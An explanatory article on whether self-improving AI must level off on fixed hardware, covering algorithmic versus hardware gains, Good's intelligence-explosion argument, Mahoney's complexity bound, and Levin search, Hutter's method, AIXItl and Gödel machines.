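# Self-improving AI on fixed hardware and with growing computing power

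## What fixed hardware means, and the two ways an AI system gains capability

What an AI system can do depends on its program, the machine that runs it, and its budget, meaning how much of the machine's time the system may spend on a task. Developers improve AI by writing better programs and by obtaining more computing power, and an AI system that took over their work could do either. Several proofs and arguments conclude that a self-improving program must level off. Many of them rely on the fixed-hardware premise, which is the assumption that the program's memory and processing speed never change. This premise doesn't hold for AI developers, who keep buying chips, so how far those proofs and arguments apply to AI development depends on how much of the gain in capability comes from the program and how much from the machine.

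### The same gain from a program or from a machine

Suppose a computer has to put a million names in alphabetical order. A simple program compares every name with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons, or a little over eight minutes at a billion comparisons a second. A better program, merge sort, splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the two halves by repeatedly taking whichever front name comes first. It needs at most about 19 million comparisons and finishes in a fiftieth of a second. The simple program would finish just as quickly on a machine 26,000 times as fast. Someone who sees only the finishing times cannot tell whether the program or the machine improved.

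The hardware speedup that a better program can replace grows with the size of the job. For a list of a thousand names, merge sort saves a factor of only about 56. Improvements to the program also have a limit. No program that sorts by comparing names can guarantee to sort a million of them in fewer than about 18.5 million comparisons. Merge sort comes close to that minimum, and once a program reaches it, only a faster machine can speed up the sort.

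In chess, by contrast, better software helps much more than faster hardware. Each further move that a program looks ahead multiplies the positions to examine by roughly 35, so a machine a thousand times as fast can search only about two moves deeper. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that just adding computing power to brute-force search fails in nearly every domain of real interest, including chess. The breakthroughs came from programs that use rules of thumb and learned estimates to choose which positions to examine. In principle, a fast enough machine could match a good chess program by brute force, but nobody could build one.

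In practice, the two kinds of gain tend to arrive together and multiply. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reported in 2010 that a benchmark production-planning model had become 43 million times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for 43,000, according to *Computing overhang*, an entry on the forum LessWrong. Algorithms for some other problems have improved far less. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) cites an analysis of a wide range of algorithms, in which nearly half the classes showed essentially no improvement on very large datasets over several decades.

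### Good's argument, and what "machine" covers

The idea that the machine itself might do the improving is usually traced to the statistician I. J. Good. He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, he concluded that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reprints the passage.

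Good's argument applies equally well to improvements in program and hardware. Designing a better machine may mean writing a better program for the existing computer, designing a faster chip, or wiring together more chips of a kind already on sale. This generality is part of the argument's appeal, but it is also why the argument gives no dates, since a rewritten program can be running the same afternoon while a new chip has to be made in a factory. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but declined to guess what principles later machines would use to design their successors.

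"Unquestionably" is too strong for any route to the explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use economic models to show that the explosion may not happen even when AI can do all the research. Each new idea may be harder to find than the last, or the loop may stall because it lacks an input that better AI does not supply, such as computing power or data.

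In its broad sense, recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to produce a better version of itself, or a better successor, which then does the same. Usage varies, however. Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term, and they observe that some people apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology. Favaro and Clark, in 2026, reserved it for a technology that has fully automated the process of its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", which they define as AI progress that speeds up with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs, a definition that assumes fixed hardware.

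Other definitions use different criteria. Yampolskiy requires that a system get better at improving itself, and he regards ordinary self-optimising software, which soon hits diminishing returns, as a lesser form. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes bounded self-improvement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external test, from the open-ended kind, in which it also changes its own criteria or the mechanism by which it improves. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in the survey study the bounded kind, so a paper with "self-improving" in its title is rarely evidence about Good's intelligence explosion.

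Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Some writers use an earlier starting point. The *Superintelligence FAQ* uses the word for the whole passage from below human level to above it, which makes any given takeoff look longer.

### What computing power is for

The usual unit of computation in AI is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute goes into producing a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, mostly in runs that never become a product. Inference compute goes into running the finished model. It is called test-time compute when a developer uses more of it to get a better answer, by letting the model reason for longer or make several attempts.

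One chip can serve any of these purposes, but its effect on a self-improvement loop depends on which. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, training compute combines with good algorithms to produce a capable AI system. Experiment compute and inference compute combine with human labour and the AI system's own ability to produce the next round of better algorithms. A company may therefore speed up its research without buying more chips, by moving some from answering customers' questions to running its automated researchers.

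The other source of gain is everything that is not raw hardware. Eth and Davidson count as software the architecture of a model, the training method, the techniques for obtaining good data, and the scaffolding around the model. That scaffolding, also called a harness, gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. To put all of this on one scale with hardware, researchers define algorithmic efficiency, written A, by how little physical compute a program needs to reach a given capability. If A doubles, half the compute suffices. Then

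effective compute = A × physical compute.

Suppose a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train and a new method reaches the same test scores with a quarter of that. A has risen fourfold. The developer can train an equally capable model with less compute, or use the full 10²⁵ FLOP to get a model that would have taken 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old method. Eth and Davidson note that AI companies do both. OpenAI's step from GPT-3.5 to the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly a saving. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cut the cost of training a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

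Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that the definition treats an innovation as saving the same factor at every scale of training, although some innovations save far more in large runs than in small ones. Better data may also account for much of what is called algorithmic progress. A saving in training compute need not bring an equal saving when the model runs, so inference should be counted separately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) does this by multiplying physical training compute, algorithmic efficiency in training, and inference compute to measure total AI research effort.

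Effective compute also obscures how much progress could continue on fixed hardware, because it combines gains from hardware and algorithms in a single figure. Genewein and colleagues describe better algorithms as having an effect "as if hardware fleets were grown". They multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms, and round the result down to tenfold growth a year. If the number and quality of chips were fixed, the first two factors would drop out. The factor of 3 might not hold either, because researchers found those algorithms while their supply of chips was growing.

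### Three versions of the premise

The fixed-hardware premise is that a self-improving program keeps the same memory and the same number of operations per second throughout. This leaves open which hardware's memory and operations are counted. For example, a company might have 1,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and an AI system that answers a question in ten seconds on one chip, using 10¹⁶ operations.

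On the strictest reading, fixed hardware means that the program and all its successors must run on the same chip, with the same memory and speed. This doesn't limit how long they run. The system could spend a day on a question instead of ten seconds, and so use 8,640 times as many operations. Proofs about what a program can achieve with finite memory and speed use this definition, and some also assume a time limit.

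Fixed hardware can also mean that the total stock of chips stays the same. Eth and Davidson use this meaning when they ask whether an intelligence explosion could occur with "a constant amount of computer hardware". It is a much looser limit, because the company can still rearrange its chips to do more than one chip can. It could put all 1,000 chips on one question, and if the work splits up well, the answer gets a thousand times the computation in the same ten seconds. If a rewritten program needs a tenth of the operations, the same chips can run ten times as many copies.

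The last version fixes the budget for each answer, in this case at 10¹⁶ operations. People who compare two models at equal computation per answer assume this version, often without saying so. It allows any amount of new hardware. The company might buy 9,000 more chips, use them to train a better model of the same size, and then show that the new model gives better answers for the same 10¹⁶ operations. That comparison would be fair, but it wouldn't prove a pure software advance, because the new chips produced the gain.

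So a result can assume any one of these without the others, and much of the apparent disagreement about self-improvement comes from people having different ones in mind.

### Where redesign ends and acquisition begins

Under one proposed definition, an agent has modified itself into another agent only if the second has the same hardware resources as the first. The rule is meant to separate self-modification from emulation. A person with a pencil and enough paper can emulate any computer program by working through it by hand, but that person has not become the program. The paper is extra memory, and human brains remain about as hard to rewrite as before.

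The proposal includes a measure called the emulation penalty, which indicates how far an agent is from being able to turn itself into anything its hardware could support. For each program, the running time of the agent's fastest imitation is divided by the time the program would need if it ran directly on the agent's machine. The penalty is the largest of these ratios. An AI system that can write and run machine code has a penalty of 1. The proposal's guesses are 10 to 100 for a system confined to a higher-level programming language, and billions or more for one that has to use an external paper tape.

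This distinction is useful, but applying it requires defining "the same hardware resources". Suppose the AI system in the example discovers that 900 of the company's chips are idle at night and rewrites the scheduling software to use them. It has acquired hardware by the one-chip standard but written a better program by the total-stock standard. The same problem arises with memory, on a smaller scale. Chen and colleagues count stored notes and skill libraries as part of the harness, so an AI agent that fills an empty disk with lessons from its past work is improving its software, but it is also using memory that it did not use before.

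Not everyone draws the line at hardware. Yampolskiy counts a system that engineers a faster type of memory as recursively self-improving, but not one that buys more memory of the type it already has, because the purchase makes it no better at making improvements. Genewein and colleagues likewise include chip designs and manufacturing processes among the things a self-improving AI might produce. The same-hardware rule would exclude both buying and inventing hardware. No single boundary is the true one, because they suit different questions. The same-hardware rule suits the question of what a program can do without outside help.

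The distinction between software and hardware gains matters for forecasting because the two proceed at different speeds. Better software doesn't require new factories, so Eth and Davidson think a software-only explosion could be especially fast. They also expect hardware to keep growing, which would make an explosion more likely than their analysis of a fixed hardware stock implies. The distinction also matters for policy, because most proposals for governing AI track chips or set thresholds in training compute, and neither method would detect a rapid advance on existing chips.

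Assumptions about hardware can shift a forecast by decades. The reference scenarios in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) assume the opposite of fixed hardware: physical infrastructure expands as quickly as the software needs. The paper then drops that assumption in an illustration where the step from human-level AI to superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase in compute, and the effective supply grows by a quarter each year. With no spare capacity at the start, that increase takes around twenty years, however quickly the software might otherwise have advanced.

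Steady purchases of hardware speed up progress more than they change the shape of its curve. If software and chips each grow exponentially, their product also grows exponentially, at a faster but constant rate. For that rate to rise, at least one of the two has to feed back on itself strongly enough to accelerate, and then the time each round of feedback takes matters a great deal. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time and describes it as a neglected parameter with a pivotal role. A loop that rewrites code and a loop that designs, manufactures and installs chips have very different generation times, even if both bring the same gain per round.

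## What finite memory and time rule out for a self-improving program

On the strictest reading of fixed hardware, a program and all its successors share one machine whose memory never grows. If every rewrite makes the program strictly better by some fixed measure, self-improvement on such a machine must end. Memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible settings, so the machine can hold at most 2ⁿ different programs. No version can recur, because it would have to be better than itself, so the program can improve at most 2ⁿ − 1 times.

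For a machine with one terabyte of memory, n is 8 × 10¹², and the number of possible programs is about 10 to the power of 2.4 × 10¹², a number with about 2.4 trillion digits. A program that had improved itself a billion times a second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10²⁶ improvements, and even a 100-bit machine has more possible programs than that. So improvement has a limit, but no program will ever reach it by working through all the possible programs.

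The count is also almost useless for predicting where progress will stop. Yampolskiy describes a program that rewrites other programs to run faster and is then applied to its own source code. It might gain 20% on the first pass and 3% on the second, and after a few more passes its method would find no further improvements, even though nearly all the possible programs were still untried. The size of each improvement matters too. A trillion rewrites could add up to very little, while a single change from a simple sorting program to merge sort can make sorting thousands of times faster.

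Eth and Davidson, who take a software-only explosion seriously, accept that a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite, though extremely large, number of distinct algorithms. They also accept that progress has to slow as AI systems approach the best of these algorithms, and that other limits may be much lower. But they see no good reason to expect the ceiling to be just above the first AI systems that can replace human AI researchers, since humans are presumably only the first species on Earth clever enough to do science.

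Searching a very large set of programs doesn't have to take long. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) models a process in which each program generates possible replacements and a score determines whether one takes over. In simulations of a restricted version, the running time grew only with the logarithm of the number of programs. The logarithm of 2ⁿ is proportional to n, so if the pattern held for a terabyte, which is very doubtful, the search would take trillions of steps instead of a number with trillions of digits. However, the model starts with a score that ranks the programs, while a real system would have to find out which of two programs is better. Universal search and the Gödel machine, which look for better programs by searching through all of them, face the same difficulty.

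Each added bit of memory doubles the number of possible programs, and with unlimited memory that number has no limit. *When Your Own Output Becomes Your Training Data* (Ando, 2025) presents a formal model in which an AI agent reuses its outputs as inputs and, past a certain threshold, grows in internal complexity without bound. A machine with fixed memory could not do this. With n bits, it has at most 2ⁿ states, so any measure of its state has a largest value.

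Extra time does not raise the ceiling the way extra memory does. A machine with n bits of memory that receives no input and no random numbers must return to an earlier state after at most 2ⁿ steps, and then repeat the same cycle of states forever.

### What a larger budget adds

The count doesn't show whether a larger budget lets programs solve more problems. Two theorems from the 1960s, the time and space hierarchy theorems, show that it can, for budgets that grow with the length of the input. If one time limit grows fast enough compared with another, some problems can be solved within the larger limit but not by any program within the smaller one. For example, some problems can be solved in k³ steps on inputs of length k, but not in k². The same holds for memory.

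For any proposed predictor, the proof builds a program that the predictor gets wrong. Suppose a predictor takes the text of any program and works out, within a million steps, whether that program will answer yes or no. We can write a contrary program that runs the predictor on the contrary program's own text and then gives the opposite answer, so the prediction is wrong. But the contrary program takes only slightly more than a million steps, so anyone with slightly more computing time can run it and see the answer.

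The hierarchy theorems don't apply directly to one real machine, because they describe how the time or memory needed grows as inputs get longer without end. A machine with finite memory can take only finitely many inputs, and for any finite set of questions, a program could in principle look up the answers in a table. Doubling a machine's speed also doesn't change whether a method's running time grows as k² or k³. So the theorems don't predict what a company would gain from its next doubling of hardware. They also don't show that designing better AI is one of the problems that need the extra time or memory, since the problems in the proofs are artificial.

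The contrary program does apply to real machines, because the argument works for a fixed number of steps. A self-improving program therefore has no shortcut for predicting what every possible successor will do, and must take the time to run some of them to find out. A higher limit on steps lets the program check successors that it couldn't check before, but for each new limit there is another contrary program that it can't check within that limit.

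### Better methods and faster machines

How much a faster machine helps depends on how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. For a million items, replacing a sorting method that takes k² steps for k items with one that takes k log₂ k reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 50,000, equivalent to 15 to 16 doublings of hardware speed. At one doubling every two years, faster hardware would take about three decades to provide the same gain. The simple program in the opening example compares each pair of names only once, which halves its work and takes one doubling off the total. With the better method, each further doubling of speed lets the machine sort almost twice as many items in the same time.

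Faster hardware helps far less with other problems. One example is checking whether any selection from k numbers adds up to exactly a given total. Trying every selection takes 2ᵏ steps, so a machine that tries a billion selections a second can handle 46 numbers in a day. Each doubling of speed adds one number, so a machine a thousand times as fast can handle 56, and reaching 100 would take 54 doublings. If no better method existed, a self-improving program could not get much further through cleverness or any realistic purchase of hardware.

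The program can solve this problem faster by splitting the numbers into two halves, listing every total that each half can make, sorting the two lists and looking for a total from each that together add up to the target. With 70 numbers, each list has about 34 billion entries. At eight bytes per entry, both lists fit in about half a terabyte, and the machine can sort and match them in under an hour. Trying every selection from the 70 numbers would take the same machine about 37,000 years.

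The better method also makes memory the limit instead of time. For 74 numbers the lists would need over two terabytes, so a one-terabyte machine runs out of memory long before the day is over. If the method stays the same, a faster processor then doesn't help, while each doubling of memory lets the machine handle two more numbers. A bound that treats "hardware" as a single quantity can't represent this difference, which is a reason to be careful with claims that a problem is limited by hardware in general.

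### Yampolskiy's hardware limits

Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015) lists many reasons why self-improving software might stall, several of them based on hardware. The first is that all software needs hardware, and physical limits such as the speed of light and quantum noise restrict what any hardware can do. This is true even when a program can acquire more machines, though Yampolskiy says we are obviously far from running out of matter for building computers.

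He also infers that intelligence is tied to matter, because more complex systems have more components. That inference supports an upper limit on intelligence for any given amount of matter, which already follows from counting the possible programs. It doesn't support a fixed amount of intelligence per unit of matter, since merge sort gets its factor of 50,000 without any additional matter.

Another limit comes from the problems themselves and doesn't depend on hardware. A program that plays checkers perfectly can't get any better at it, and some mathematical problems have no general solution at any level of intelligence. More memory or time would let the checkers program answer sooner but would not improve its moves. This limit matters less than it seems to for a general-purpose AI system, which can still improve at other tasks after it has mastered checkers.

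Yampolskiy concludes that some problems will always remain only approximately solvable and that "any improvements in solutions will come from additional hardware resources not higher intelligence". The argument assumes that the classes P and NP are different, which is unproven but which nearly all computer scientists believe. A problem is in P if some program can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size k, such as k² or k³. It is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. If the two classes are different, the hardest problems in NP have no method that is both fast and exact in every case.

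A better method can still make a hard problem much faster to solve on the same hardware. Finding a selection of numbers that adds up to a given total is among the hardest problems in NP, yet splitting the list into two halves reduced the time from 37,000 years to less than an hour on the same machine. Approximate solutions can also improve without new hardware. Dividing a set of jobs between two workers so that they finish as early as possible is hard in the same sense. If each job in turn goes to whoever is free first, the work may take up to 50% longer than the shortest possible time. If the jobs are handed out the same way but from longest to shortest, it takes at most 17% longer. Putting the jobs in that order takes almost no computing.

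A weaker claim still holds. Once a program uses the best possible method for a problem, further gains have to come from hardware. But when that method takes 2ᵏ steps, better hardware also helps very little, so these problems give little reason to expect bigger machines to succeed where better programs fail.

Yampolskiy argues that a system needs all of its memory to model itself, so it has none left to record the result, and that any memory it adds becomes part of what it has to model. This rules out a complete, uncompressed simulation of a machine inside itself, however much memory the machine has. But a program can rewrite itself without simulating the whole machine. Its source code usually takes up a small part of the memory, and compilers (programs that translate source code into machine instructions) routinely compile themselves.

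Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a problem but rewrites itself into one that can. Then the rewriting was just a step in solving the problem, so the original program could solve it, which is a contradiction. The argument only works if "can solve" allows unlimited time. A program might need an hour to write a successor that answers in one second, but the original could not have answered that fast. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky dismisses the general idea that whatever builds a system must already be as smart as the system, calling it the "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist" sophistry. Given enough time, the original program does match its successor on that problem, but fixed-hardware arguments are supposed to be about machines with limited time.

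### Mahoney's closed system

Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, proposed a formal model of self-improvement in 2008. In the model, which Yampolskiy summarises, a goal is a rule that scores every output. A program has that goal if its score keeps rising as it gets more time to run. Roughly, one program improves on another if it scores higher in the same running time. A recursively self-improving program is one that can output an improved successor, which outputs a further improvement, and so on forever.

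Mahoney then proved a bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of these successors. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, however much time and memory that takes. Anyone who has the first program and the number m can reconstruct the program that exists after m rewrites by running the first program, then running its output, and so on for m rounds. Writing down m takes about log₂ m bits, so m rewrites add little more than that to the complexity of the original. A billion rewrites add about 30 bits, and a billion billion add about 60, less than it takes to store eight letters of text. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

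Adding computing power barely affects this bound. Kolmogorov complexity sets no limit on time or memory, so a faster machine helps only by fitting in more rewrites. Doubling the number of rewrites raises the bound by one bit. Information from outside has a far larger effect. If the program reads and stores a terabyte of random data, its complexity can rise by 8 trillion bits.

Mahoney excluded such information on purpose. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) first asked for a model and ruled out simulations in which agents receive outside information on how to improve, or in which an external test selects among random changes. "They have to figure it out for themselves", he wrote. Three months later, in a message that Denis (2008) reproduces in *A model of RSI*, he listed evolution, human education and machine learning among the things he would not count as recursive self-improvement.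 By that standard, the model does not cover the AI systems that companies now train on outside data. The blog post *2 Futures* (2009) criticises the model for excluding learning, arguing that a system that rapidly improves by learning would be essentially as dangerous as one that improves without it.

Mahoney also conceded in that message that his definitions don't distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program whose output improves with more running time. This makes the model less useful for studying self-modification, but it shows that more running time can raise performance in a system whose complexity hardly changes.

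Even for a closed system, complexity is a poor measure of ability. In the mailing-list discussion *Is there a model for RSI?*, Peter de Blanc considered an endless numbered series of machines, each of which builds the next. Each machine might, for instance, copy itself exactly but raise the model number by one. Only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so some machine in the series must eventually build one that is more complex than the first. This refutes the claim, which Yampolskiy repeats, that a machine can never output a more complex machine. But the machines in this example never get better at anything, and their model numbers just get longer at the logarithmic rate that Mahoney's bound allows.

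A program's ability can also rise a great deal while its Kolmogorov complexity stays almost the same. The rules of checkers fit on a page and determine the best moves in every position. A program that starts with the rules and works out perfect play gains almost no complexity, because a short program could derive the same moves. Deriving them does take an enormous amount of computing. Yudkowsky imagines a 400-bit program that, with unlimited memory, simulates a universe in which life evolves and a vast civilisation grows up. The civilisation would have a complexity of at most 400 bits, yet it would be far better at mathematics than we are.

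Complexity does matter for one kind of ability. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* notes that a program must itself be highly complex to learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had proved this in 2006. *2 Futures* tried to get around the result with a simple program that makes better predictions the longer it runs. Legg replied in the comments that this fails because, whatever fixed amount of time the program gets for each prediction, it still can't learn to predict some sequences. But he told readers who wanted to build roughly human-level AI not to worry about the theorem, because the theoretical problem disappears once there is a computable limit on how long the sequences take to generate.

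A closed system can't discover facts that its starting information leaves open. However long it runs, a sealed program can't work out how many chips are in a particular warehouse, or which of several possible drugs works in patients, unless the answer follows from the information it started with. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction when he says that looking at the stars helps someone find out where in the universe they are but teaches them little new mathematics. Much of AI research is closer to the mathematics. A system can run a new training method and an old one on a dataset it already holds and see which does better. Mahoney's bound doesn't limit how much it can improve this way, but the computing time for the runs does.

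## How much the best possible program could gain on one machine

Testing candidate programs takes computing time, so the speed of the best possible search method matters. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a method that needs no insight into the problem and is still, in a precise sense, as fast as any program could be. This might suggest that a self-improving program has little left to gain on the same machine.

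### Levin's universal search

Levin search works on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) reviews the method. It runs every possible program in parallel and gives a program of l bits a share 2⁻ˡ of the machine's time. A 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time, and an 11-bit program gets half of that. The method checks each answer a program prints and stops at the first correct one.

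One version, SEARCH, gets the same effect by working in rounds. Each round restarts the programs, doubles the number of steps each may take, and allows programs one bit longer than before.

The cost follows from the shares. Suppose an l-bit program could find and check the answer in t steps with the machine to itself. By the time the whole search has taken T steps, this program has had T/2ˡ of them. It finishes when T/2ˡ reaches t, so

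total time ≤ 2ˡ × t.

For a 100-bit program, 2ˡ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If the program alone would need one second, the search could take 4 × 10²² years, about three trillion times the age of the universe. A 100-bit program is very short, about the length of a dozen letters of text. Each further bit doubles the search time, so a machine twice as fast can handle exactly one more bit in the same time.

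The factor 2ˡ doesn't grow with the problem. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025), which applies the bound to AI agents, acknowledges that a general solver nearly as efficient as the best specialised one sounds too good to be true. Computer scientists call such a method optimal up to a constant factor. For any other program, there is a number c such that the method never takes more than c times as long as that program on any input. The number may depend on the other program but not on the input, and it can be arbitrarily large.

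Levin search therefore beats any program whose running time grows faster than the best one's, but only on large enough problems, and these can be very large. A simple program that tries every selection from a list of k numbers needs 2ᵏ steps, while splitting the list into halves takes roughly the square root of that number. Even if someone could write the splitting method in 100 bits, which is optimistic, Levin search would need about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many steps as that method. It would overtake the simple program only for lists of more than 200 numbers, at which point both would need about 10⁶⁰ steps.

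Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, studied whether universal search's slowdown could grow as a fixed power of the program's length instead of exponentially. If it could, P would equal NP. Whenever some selection from k numbers adds up to the target, a program that just prints that selection needs little more than k bits, one for each number, and finishes almost at once. A universal search with this smaller slowdown would therefore find the selection quickly for every such list, and this problem is among the hardest in NP.

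Hutter reports that researchers have nonetheless used Levin search, "when handled with care", to solve some rather difficult machine-learning problems. This can work only if the solution is very short in the programming language they choose.

### Hutter's method and its constants

Levin search doesn't help when checking an answer takes as long as finding it. Hutter's example is multiplying two matrices (square tables of numbers), where he knew of no way to check the product faster than the best known way to compute it. His own method looks for proofs about programs instead of checking answers. It covers "well-defined" problems. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes these as problems whose solutions have formal proofs of correctness and provable time limits that are quick to compute.

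The method starts from a program, or just a formal specification, that defines the right answers. It spends a tenth of the machine's time writing out all possible proofs and keeping those which show that some program p always gives the right answers within a time limit tₚ. Another tenth goes to working out these time limits for the input at hand. With the remaining 80%, the method runs whichever program currently has the lowest limit. Hutter proved that the total time is at most

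5 × tₚ + dₚ × (the time needed to compute tₚ) + cₚ

for every program p that has such a proof. Neither dₚ nor cₚ depends on the input.

The factor of 5 comes from how the method runs the chosen program. It allows 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, each time starting again with the best program found so far. A program that needs t steps finishes during an attempt of at most about 2t steps, and the earlier attempts add up to about 2t more. The total is about 4t steps, which take as long on 80% of the machine as 5t steps would on all of it.

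Hutter removed Levin's huge multiplier on the running time but introduced huge constants elsewhere. The constant cₚ is the time needed to find the right proof. For a proof of m bits, it is about 40 × 2ᵐ⁺¹ × m² steps, because there are up to 2ᵐ⁺¹ candidate proofs of that length or shorter, and checking each takes on the order of m² steps. If the proof has 1,000 bits, equivalent to about 125 letters of text, finding it takes over 10³⁰⁰ steps. A machine that had performed 10¹⁸ operations a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶. The other constant, dₚ, grows exponentially with the combined length of the program and its time limit.

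The usual way of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ steps. Suppose a much faster program exists that nobody has found, with a 1,000-bit proof that it works. Hutter's method would eventually find and run it, but only after a search of roughly 10³⁰⁰ steps. The usual program would finish before then unless n were at least about 10¹⁰⁰. A matrix that size has 10²⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. On any matrix that people could store, the method would therefore run the usual program at about a fifth of its normal speed.

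Hutter calls his estimates of the constants "tremendous" and presents the paper partly as a warning about notation that leaves constants out. He notes that the search for proofs doesn't depend on the input, so a machine that remembers its progress incurs cₚ only once. He also speculates that special kinds of proof, which a computer can check exponentially faster, might shrink the constants to their logarithms. His formula makes that hard to believe, because faster checking would reduce the m² but not the 2ᵐ⁺¹, which comes from the number of candidate proofs.

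The restriction to programs with proofs is essential. Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a faster one. But these faster programs keep getting longer, so on a machine with limited memory the series must stop.

### AIXItl

Many tasks, such as controlling a robot or trading, have no single answer to check, and the program has to act, see what happens and act again. Hutter's model for such tasks is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable way its surroundings might behave, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) also defines a version, now known as AIXItl, that considers only programs of at most l bits that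 take at most t steps to choose an action.

Before it acts, AIXItl checks all possible proofs up to a certain length and keeps every program proven never to overestimate its own future reward. To choose each action, it runs all the remaining programs and follows the one with the highest reward estimate. Up to 2ˡ programs may remain, so each choice takes about t × 2ˡ computation steps. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* proves that AIXItl does at least as well, measured by estimated reward, as any single program within the limits that has a short enough proof. AIXItl passes over a program that acts well if the program's reward estimate is too low.

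On a fixed machine, this formula determines how long the programs can be. With a budget of 10¹⁶ operations for each action and a million operations for each program, AIXItl can compare programs of up to 33 bits, or about four letters of text. A budget a thousand times as large adds only ten bits. The preparation is even more demanding, because the proofs are typically much longer than the programs and the time to go through them grows exponentially with their length. AIXItl also isn't the best computable agent of its kind, according to *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018).

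### The Gödel machine and its hardware

Levin's and Hutter's methods never change their own search procedure, so they cannot reduce the constants that come with it. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) set out to remove this restriction. A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements, as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile.

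The machine runs an ordinary problem solver alongside a search for proofs. The proofs start from axioms about its initial code, surroundings, rewards and costs, goal and hardware. The hardware axioms specify how each instruction changes memory from one clock tick to the next. This rule is hardwired, so the machine can't change it by rewriting its code. The axioms can describe a computer with limited storage.

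The machine rewrites itself only when it has proved that switching now has higher expected value than continuing with its current program. Searching for proofs takes time that the machine could spend earning rewards, and the comparison takes this into account. Suppose a machine earns one point an hour and finds a rewrite that would double its earnings but take ten hours to install, during which it would earn nothing. With 900 hours left to run, it would earn 1,780 points by rewriting and 900 by continuing unchanged. With 15 hours left, it would earn 10 points by rewriting and 15 by continuing, so it would keep its current program.

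The value of carrying on also includes the chance of finding something better. If the current program, with 900 hours left, would find another rewrite in five hours that takes as long to install as the first but triples the earnings, carrying on is worth 2,660 points. Rewriting now would then be a mistake, and a machine with sound axioms couldn't prove otherwise. For this reason Schmidhuber calls every rewrite that the machine makes "globally optimal". This means only that the rewrite beats waiting for anything the current search would find in the time left, so a far better program might exist that the search would never reach.

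The original searcher, which Schmidhuber bases on Levin's method, also has to find the first proof. If the shortest program that generates the proof has 100 bits, the search again takes about 10³⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Some first proofs are easy to find. In one of his examples, the machine starts by running AIXItl in a world where the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly. A short proof could then show that it would be better to abandon AIXItl's long preparation and start pressing.

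Schmidhuber isn't worried about useful rewrites that can't be proved useful, because "humans cannot do much either" in such cases. This is the weakest part of his argument, since engineers routinely adopt changes that did well in tests without proof that they will help, and today's self-modifying AI agents do the same.

The rule behind the hardware axioms can't change, but Schmidhuber sees "no reason why a Gödel machine should not augment its own hardware." He imagines one that lives 100 years and spends ten of them building a faster computer. If it received no reward while building, and its rewards afterwards rose in proportion to its speed, any computer more than about 11% faster would increase its total reward. In the formal model, the new computer would most naturally count as part of the machine's surroundings. So the axioms describe the computer the machine starts with and don't limit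 what it may build or use later.

Hutter's theorem comes closer to assuming fixed hardware. He measures every program on the same model of a computer, which rules out gains from a computer that does more in each step. But his model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a real machine might run out of storage long before the search finished.

### The room inside the constant

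Almost all the software progress people care about would fit within these constants. For example, the 43,000-fold gain from better algorithms on the production-planning benchmark corresponds to only about 15 bits of program length in Levin's bound. A method can be optimal up to a constant even if another program does the same job 10³⁰ times faster on the same machine, so the theorems don't rule out large gains from redesign.

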